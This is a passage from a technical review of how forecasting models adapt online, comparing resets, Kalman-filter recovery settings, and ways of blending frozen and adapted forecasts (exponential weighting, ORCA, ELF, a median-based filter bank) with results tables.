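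These 159 reloads are the only forecasting results among the studies discussed here that involve restoring saved models. They are not a test of rollback, because RG-TTA reloads a model when conditions look familiar, not when an update has done harm. The tests also did not include sensor faults. The case for the accept-or-discard procedure therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on practice in other fields.

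### Resets in image classification

Resets have been used for longer in image classification than in forecasting. A classifier that learns from its own predictions can *collapse*, assigning nearly every image to the same few classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, ICLR 2026) reviews the main responses to this problem. CoTTA (2022) randomly restores some parameters to their original values during adaptation. RDumb (2023) restores the whole model at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 steps.

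A fixed interval can be too short or too long, and a full reset also erases useful learning. Lim and colleagues therefore make both the timing and the extent of the reset depend on the model's predictions. They average the classifier's outputs over a batch, convert them to class probabilities p, and calculate

$$C = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability. The method resets layers when C exceeds its running average. The further C exceeds the average, the more layers the method restores, starting at the output, where corruption tends to begin. With 15 layers and a reset share of one half, it restores the last eight. A penalty then pulls parameters that were important for earlier images back towards their accumulated values.

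The table shows percent accuracy on the hardest version of a long stream of corrupted images. The original model scored 1.27 percent without adaptation.

| Adaptation method | No added reset | RDumb | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.32 | 9.77 | 17.10 |
| EATA | 0.82 | 11.09 | 16.22 |
| ROID | 12.48 | 15.41 | 22.21 |

Without resets, ETA and EATA did worse than the original model. On an easier stream, RDumb reduced ROID's accuracy from 49.88 to 49.69 percent, while the new method raised it to 51.41 percent.

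Varying the interval between resets and sometimes resetting only part of the model both improved accuracy. On the hard stream with ROID, one version of the full method reached 21.36 percent. Accuracy fell to 17.16 percent when resets came every 20,000 steps, and to 15.99 percent when every reset covered the whole model. Lim and colleagues also ran a test in which the length of each type of corruption varied at random. In that test, RDumb lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard stream from 16.51 to 15.99 percent, while their method raised it to 21.56 percent.

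In another test, lowering the threshold caused more resets when there was no real collapse, and accuracy improved. The paper's explanation is that a batch with skewed predictions would have trained the classifier badly anyway.

All of these results concern image models, and false alarms may do more harm in forecasting. A forecaster learns from measured outcomes, so an unnecessary reset can discard a correct adjustment, such as the offset for a real cold store. The trigger also cannot be used directly, because it relies on class probabilities, which a forecaster does not produce.

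### The Weather failure

Han and colleagues found a case in which a reset turned a short disturbance into a lasting failure. It involved the full gate, their Kalman adapter with a spike check and a martingale alarm, running on the Weather stream without added contamination. An alarm, which in these tests often went off without any harmful change, started a 50-step recovery period with four effects:

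- It multiplied the covariance P by four.
- It multiplied the process noise, which makes P grow between labels, by ten. This increase then faded over the 50 steps.
- It set the forgetting factor to 0.95.
- It switched off the spike check.

A reset that multiplies P by four raises the gain, so each new label moves the adapter further. For a single offset, the gain is P/(P + R), where R is the expected label noise. If P is one ninth of R, the gain is 0.1, and a label that is 20 too high moves the offset by 2. After the reset, the gain is 0.31, and the same label moves the offset by 6.2.

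With immediate feedback, a disturbance appeared at steps 18,536 to 18,538, half an hour of ten-minute readings. The noise increase had faded only from ten times to 9.6 times, so the recovery period had begun about two steps earlier. The filter was therefore unusually responsive and had no spike check when the extreme errors arrived. The full gate diverged in all three runs with TiRex and all three with Chronos-2. It did not diverge with TimesFM 2.5, but its error was at least seven times that of the adapter without safeguards.

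Han and colleagues then tested the parts of the response separately. The divergence counts in the table cover 450 runs on all five streams, while the errors are for clean Weather data with immediate feedback.

| Version | Diverged, immediate feedback | Diverged, delayed feedback | Error, TiRex | Error, Chronos-2 | Error, TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
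| Adapter without safeguards | 0 | 1 | 2.03 | 3.58 | 0.36 |
| Full gate | 60 | 2 | diverged | diverged | 2.6–3.1 |
| Covariance reset only | 60 | 2 | diverged | diverged | 2.5–3.0 |
| Extra process noise only | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.9–4.2 | 0.38 |
| Forgetting factor only | 0 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| Full gate without covariance reset | 1 | 3 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.14 |

The covariance reset alone reproduced the failure, and removing it from the full gate cut the divergences from 60 to 1. The 60 divergences were probably six failures counted ten times, because six runs diverged on the clean stream and Han and colleagues repeated each run under ten contamination settings. The evidence is therefore strong for this half hour of data but weaker for how often such failures happen elsewhere.

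The covariance reset leaves the adapter's slopes and intercepts unchanged, so it does not return the adapter to safe parameters. If the disturbance has already distorted them, the distorted values stay in use, and the next labels can move them even further. None of the versions in the table performs a rollback, which would restore the slopes and intercepts from before the disturbance, along with the smaller P saved at that time.

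Immediate feedback uses outcomes that have not happened yet, so no deployed system could have failed in exactly this way. With delayed feedback, the full gate withstood the disturbance in every run. But the reset still did harm, as removing it from the full gate lowered the error in all 20 runs of each model on clean Weather data. The average error fell from 0.52 to 0.32 with TiRex, from 8.74 to 2.33 with Chronos-2 and from 1.63 to 0.32 with TimesFM 2.5. Even without the reset, all three averages remained well above the frozen model's error.

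### Capping the response

Even without the covariance reset, the full gate can restart its recovery period whenever another alarm goes off. Han and colleagues therefore also tested a *capped* response, which removes the reset and ignores further alarms until the 50-step recovery period ends. It keeps the extra process noise and the forgetting factor of 0.95.

With immediate feedback, the capped version diverged in 1 of 450 runs, and never on clean data. On clean Weather data, its error was 0.28 to 0.31 with TiRex and 0.35 to 0.36 with Chronos-2. These errors were far lower than those of the adapter without safeguards but higher than those of the frozen model.

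Leaving the spike check on during recovery raised the number of divergences from 1 to 47. Skipped labels let the filter's uncertainty grow, which may again have made the filter too responsive, but the test does not isolate the cause.

In the 36 runs where the unprotected adapter had beaten the frozen model on clean data, the capped version kept a median of 96 percent of that improvement with 5 percent spikes, compared with 71 percent for the full gate. With the same spikes, the unprotected adapter did worse than the frozen model.

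Despite that median, the capped version did poorly on ETTm1, where spikes multiplied its average error by 5.7, compared with 3.7 for the unprotected adapter. The capped version also failed against longer faults. Under level shifts, it and every other version lost about three times the original improvement. Under freezes, it did far worse than the frozen model, but the unprotected adapter did not.

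Those 36 runs all used immediate feedback. With delayed feedback, the capped version diverged in two runs, the same number as the full gate. On clean Weather data with Chronos-2, its average error was 2.89, about 18 times the frozen model's.

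## Can the original model limit the damage?

The adapted model does not have to replace the frozen one. If both keep forecasting, an operator can blend their forecasts:

$$\hat y = w\,\hat y_{\text{adapted}} + (1-w)\,\hat y_{\text{frozen}}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Suppose the meter is working again, but the adapter still adds an offset of 50 left over from the fault. It forecasts 150 kilowatt-hours, while the frozen model correctly forecasts 100. If the adapter's weight is w = 0.2, the blend forecasts 110, so its squared error is 100 instead of the adapter's 2,500. But if a cold store has raised the load to 150, the same blend falls 40 short. The methods in this section therefore adjust the weights according to how accurate each model's forecasts have been.

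### Setting the weights from past losses

*Exponential weighting* can blend any number of forecasts, which usually start with equal weights. When an outcome arrives, the method computes each forecast's loss ℓ, reduces its weight accordingly and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_j}}$$

Suppose three forecasts have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, and the rate η is 1. The exponentials of the negative losses are 0.368, 0.301 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. If the next losses are the same, the weights become 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01.

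After many updates, the weights depend only on each forecast's total loss so far, so the method responds slowly to change. If the frozen model's loss has been 0.1 lower than the adapter's each hour for 1,000 hours, its total loss is 100 lower. If a lasting change then makes the adapter's loss 0.5 lower each hour, the adapter needs 200 hours to catch up, whatever the rate.

### What the regret bound promises

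*Regret* is the blend's total loss minus the total loss of whichever single forecast turns out to be best. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, give the classical limit on it for K forecasts and T updates:

$$R_T \le L_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K}$$

The limit holds for convex losses, such as squared error, if no loss exceeds L_max and the operator sets the rate to suit L_max and T. With three forecasts and a maximum loss of 1, the regret over 10,000 hours is at most 74, or 0.0074 per hour. If the frozen model is one of the three, the blend's total loss is at most 74 higher than the frozen model's. The average excess per hour shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer.

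But the bound limits only the total extra loss, so a blend could have a loss 1 higher than the frozen model's every hour for three days and still satisfy it. Squared error also has no natural maximum, and the bound is 100 times higher if the largest loss is 100 instead of 1. Delayed labels weaken the bound further, by a factor of roughly ten when the delay is 96 steps.

### A fixed corrector and a learning one

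A preprint from September 2026 tests exponential weighting with delayed labels. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, who are not the group behind TAFAS, blend three forecasts:

- **The frozen forecast.**
- **The forecast with a fixed correction.** A small network learns the frozen model's errors on the training data and then stops learning. A preset limit restricts how far it can move the forecast.
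- **The forecast with an online correction.** This corrector keeps learning, with one gradient step for every 64 matured labels.

The fixed corrector can't learn a sensor fault from the stream, because it no longer trains. The online corrector can.

The method weights the three forecasts by their losses on matured labels. It divides each loss by the frozen model's error on earlier data, so the same rate of 0.1 works on every stream. Before the test begins, it replays the updates on a few hundred earlier forecasts so that the blend doesn't start with equal weights. On a dataset of exchange rates, a blend of the frozen and online forecasts matched the frozen model with this warm start and finished 5.8 percent worse than the frozen model without it.

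Kim and colleagues tested four forecasting models, two of them foundation models, on seven datasets at a horizon of 96 steps. The table shows the change in squared error relative to the frozen model across the 28 model-dataset combinations.

| Method | Average change | Worst change | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corrector alone | −2.24% | −0.09% | 28 |
| All three with equal weights | −1.54% | +9.06% | 24 |
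| All three with learned weights | −3.99% | +0.15% | 25 |

The largest gain with learned weights was 11.5 percent. When Kim and colleagues ran the online corrector alone on 14 combinations, it raised the error by 7.9 percent on average and by 65 percent in the worst case. The weighting therefore limited the damage the corrector would have done by itself.

The fixed corrector was even safer, since it improved every combination. The difference between it and the learned blend was not significant in a rank test. The blend's higher average gain came largely from ETTm1 and ETTm2, where the fixed corrector gained less than 1 percent.

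### Seven European load forecasts

Kim and colleagues also applied the method to forecasts from models that users cannot retrain. European grid operators publish a load forecast for the next day for each *bidding zone*, an area with a single electricity price. The researchers treated these forecasts as the frozen model's output and corrected them once a day at a horizon of 24 hours.

| Zone | Fixed corrector alone | Online corrector alone | Learned blend |
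|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | −41.1% | −57.5% | −57.3% |
| Germany | −25.1% | −20.5% | −25.0% |
| Italy | −9.8% | +48.2% | −10.1% |
| Portugal | −2.8% | +1.1% | −2.4% |
| Denmark | +1.0% | +84.9% | −0.5% |
| Croatia | +0.1% | +35.2% | −0.3% |
| Belgium | +0.5% | +20.6% | −0.1% |

The blend had a lower average error than the original forecast in all seven zones, and in the worst of its 35 runs, its error was only 0.37 percent higher. In Denmark and Belgium, however, the average gain was smaller than the variation between runs, so the blend mainly avoided harm there.

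Denmark's original forecast was the most accurate, and single correctors harmed it the most. One corrector, trained once on held-out data, raised its error by 102 percent. Another, which adds a running average of past errors much like the offset adapter in the earlier examples, raised it by 1,441 percent.

A simpler correction, the average of the last 200 errors, had a larger average gain than the blend, 18.1 percent compared with 13.7. It improved six zones but made Denmark 23.4 percent worse. When Kim and colleagues added it to the blend as a fourth forecast, the average gain rose to 20.9 percent, but Denmark became 5.0 percent worse.

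### Three conditions for using the blend

Kim and colleagues derived three conditions from experiments in which the protection failed.

First, the blended forecasters must change little during the label delay. A loss that becomes available today is for a forecast made at least H steps ago, and a fast-learning adapter may have changed since then. When the researchers added PETSA's fast-learning module to the blend, the blend did worse on ETTh2 with a linear model than each of its four components. This can happen if the weights always lag behind changes in which forecaster is best. For example, if two forecasts alternate between losses of 0 and 2, with one at 0 whenever the other is at 2, each averages 1, but a blend that puts all its weight on whichever did better last time has a loss of 2 every time. Making PETSA's module learn ten times more slowly removed the harm, although Kim and colleagues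 chose the slower rate after seeing the test results.

The stream must also be long enough. On the exchange-rate data at a horizon of 192, only 120 earlier forecasts were left for fitting the online corrector. The corrector happened to do well in the warm start, so it began with more than 96 percent of the weight in four of five runs. It then did badly, but the first loss could not be measured until 192 steps later. The corrector's weight fell to zero within the first quarter of the stream, yet the blend finished 23.0 percent worse than the frozen model. In the run that the researchers traced, most of the excess error came from this early period.

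Finally, the blend must learn from the same version of the outcomes that is later used to score it. Grid operators publish a provisional load figure within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. In Italy, the two differ by 9.4 percent on average. When the blend learned from provisional figures but was scored on settled ones, it improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones. In Italy, its error was 6.2 percent higher than the original forecast's.

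Learning from settled figures improved forecasts in all seven zones, even with an extra 30-day delay. Italy's error fell by 50.2 percent. In Hungary, where the two versions of the figures differ by only 0.6 percent, waiting for the settled ones reduced the gain from 53.2 to 46.9 percent.

### Faulty readings also corrupt the weights

The provisional figures are a mild, real example of biased labels. But none of the streams in this section had injected sensor faults, so the results don't show how well blending protects against a broken meter. The nearest case is a five-day defect in the training data, in the Dutch grid operator's own forecasts. The blend still improved the later Dutch forecasts by 15.0 percent, but the measured loads it learned from during the test did not contain that defect.

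To see what could go wrong, suppose a blend contains the frozen model and the offset adapter with a step size of 0.1. It forecasts one hour ahead, so losses arrive quickly. Both forecasts are correct at first, but then the meter reads 50 too high for two days.

The frozen model's squared errors against the faulty readings total 120,000, and the adapter's total about 13,000. After the repair, the adapter's forecasts are too high and add another 13,000 to its total, while the frozen model makes no errors. The adapter's total of 26,000 is still far below 120,000. Unless the frozen model had a large lead before the fault, exponential weighting therefore keeps nearly all the weight on the adapter, and the blend is almost as inaccurate after the repair as the adapter alone.

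The regret bound can still hold here because the adapter had the lower total loss against the recorded readings, but the bound does not cover loss measured against the true load.

### Letting old errors fade

ORCA, which beat the frozen model on most clean streams in the tests by Han and colleagues, gives less weight to old errors. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, a preprint from June, keep a running average ε of the absolute error for each variable, once for the frozen forecast and once for the adapted one. The adapted forecast then gets the weight

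$$c = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon_{\text{adapted}}/\tau}}{e^{-\varepsilon_{\text{frozen}}/\tau}+e^{-\varepsilon_{\text{adapted}}/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights respond to a difference in average error. If the frozen forecast has an average error of 1.0 and the adapted forecast 1.2, the adapted forecast gets a weight of 0.45 with τ = 1 and 0.12 with τ = 0.1.

In the meter example, suppose each new error contributes a tenth of the running average. The adapter still gets most of the weight during the fault, but after nine correct readings, the frozen model has the lower average error again. At that point the adapter's offset is still 19 too high, so the frozen forecast can reduce the remaining damage. With a 96-hour horizon, this switch would come days later.

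ORCA also uses the weight c, averaged over the variables, to regulate learning. When c is near 1, training pulls the adapter equally towards the new outcomes and its own earlier predictions, while a c near 0 means training uses only the new outcomes. After a repair, a low c would therefore help the adapter unlearn the fault.

Lee and colleagues address the same slowness in a method now known as ELF. It fits a separate linear forecaster to the incoming data and blends its forecasts with those of a frozen foundation model. To set the blend, ELF calculates one weight from the whole history and another from recent updates only, then combines them using exponential weighting. In tests with five foundation models, nine datasets and three horizons, ELF reduced the average error in every reported combination.

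Fentazi and colleagues tested a simpler version, ELF-mix, in their October 2026 preprint. It weights each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its recent squared error, so squared errors of 1 and 3 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The influence of old errors fades over roughly 100 labels.

The next table shows the results on ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, with frozen models trained with the published methods' own code. It also includes the RLS-Bank, which combines forecasts using a median.

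| Label delay | Frozen model | ELF's linear forecaster alone | ELF-mix | RLS-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.51 |
| 48 steps | 1.37 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.57 |
| 96 steps | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.75 |

At a delay of 96 steps, the linear forecaster alone did worse than the frozen model, but the blend did not. This is good evidence for keeping the frozen forecast, although ELF-mix's small advantage at this delay was not statistically significant. Persistence, with an error of 1.12 on this stream, beat every result in the table except ELF-mix at the shortest delay.

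Inverse-error weights are also less selective than exponential ones. When Kim and colleagues tried them on their own blend, the weights stayed nearly equal on most streams because the forecasts had errors of similar size. The worst deterioration was 2.8 percent, much larger than with exponential weighting.

### A median withstands a failing minority

RLS-Bank, by Fentazi and colleagues, runs six of the recursive least squares filters described earlier, with forgetting factors from 0.99 to 1. It then takes the median of their forecasts and the frozen model's, rather than using past losses to combine them. It does this separately for each variable and each step of the horizon.

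Suppose the seven forecasts for one hour are 98, 99, 100, 101, 103, 900 and 4,000. Their average is 772, but their median is 101. The two extreme values could be a million times larger without changing the median. Even if three filters fail, the median stays within the range of the other four forecasts. This protection works before the labels arrive.

On Electricity with a linear frozen model, the bank's error was 6.04, although two of its six filters had errors above 6,000.

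But the frozen forecast is only one of the seven values in the median. If it correctly forecasts 100 and the six filters forecast 106, 107, 108, 108, 109 and 110, the median is 108. This weakness is visible on ETTh2, where the bank's error rose with the label delay and was significantly higher than the frozen model's at delays of 48 and 96 steps. Fentazi and colleagues attribute this to a majority of mildly harmful filters and suggest keeping the result closer to the frozen forecast.

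The filters with long memories could limit the damage from a short fault. Suppose each filter has only an offset and has already run for more than a year on hourly data. A meter that reads 50 too high for two days raises the six offsets by about 19, 11, 2.3, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The frozen model's forecast doesn't change, so the median of all seven forecasts rises by only 1.2. But if a cold store really adds 50 to the readings, the median needs about 4,600 updates, or more than six months, to rise by 90 percent of that amount. The actual filters also use recent readings as inputs, which may let them follow some changes faster.

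### Why choosing the best model so far fails

An operator could instead use whichever forecast has had the lowest loss. Fentazi and colleagues tried this with the bank's forecasts, a linear frozen model and a label delay of 24 steps:

| Method | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 86.1 | 1.40 |
| Lowest total loss so far | 2.75 | 0.71 | 10.52 | 5.46 | 0.63 |
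| Median | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 6.04 | 0.60 |

Emphasising recent losses barely helped, with errors of 2.71 on ETTh2 and 10.67 on Weather, because losses become known only after a delay. If a filter starts to fail just after the operator chooses it, its forecasts stay in use until the outcomes that reveal the failure arrive, and a few such episodes can account for most of the average squared error. When the researchers allowed the method to use future outcomes, its error was only 0.93 on ETTh2 and 0.62 on Weather. The delay mattered less on Electricity, where the filter with the shortest memory did best throughout and there was little reason to switch.

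Fentazi and colleagues argue that learned weights have the same problem as selection. Their own results suggest that this isn't always so, since ELF-mix also relies on delayed losses but did better than the median on ETTh2. One likely reason is that ELF-mix blends a frozen model with a linear forecaster that weights its whole history equally, so neither changes abruptly. This fits Kim and colleagues' condition that the blended forecasters should change slowly.

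### What blending costs

Every forecaster in a blend has to run at every step, even if its weight is close to zero. A method that learns its weights must also store each forecast until the outcome arrives.

Blending can also reduce gains. With the same frozen models as in the ETTh2 table, ELF's linear forecaster alone had an error of 0.51 on ETTm1, compared with 0.56 for ELF-mix. The frozen model's error was 1.52, so giving it any weight made the forecasts worse.

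The computing time depends on the correctors. On the seven-variable ETT streams, the RLS-Bank took 0.056 milliseconds per step on one processor core, and the ELF-style corrector took about 7 milliseconds. Each filter in the bank uses four inputs, whereas the ELF-style corrector uses all 96 readings in the context window. Both are fast enough for an hourly meter, but the difference matters on streams with many variables. Fentazi and colleagues ran the ELF-style corrector only on streams with up to 21 variables, but they also ran the bank on Traffic, which has 862.
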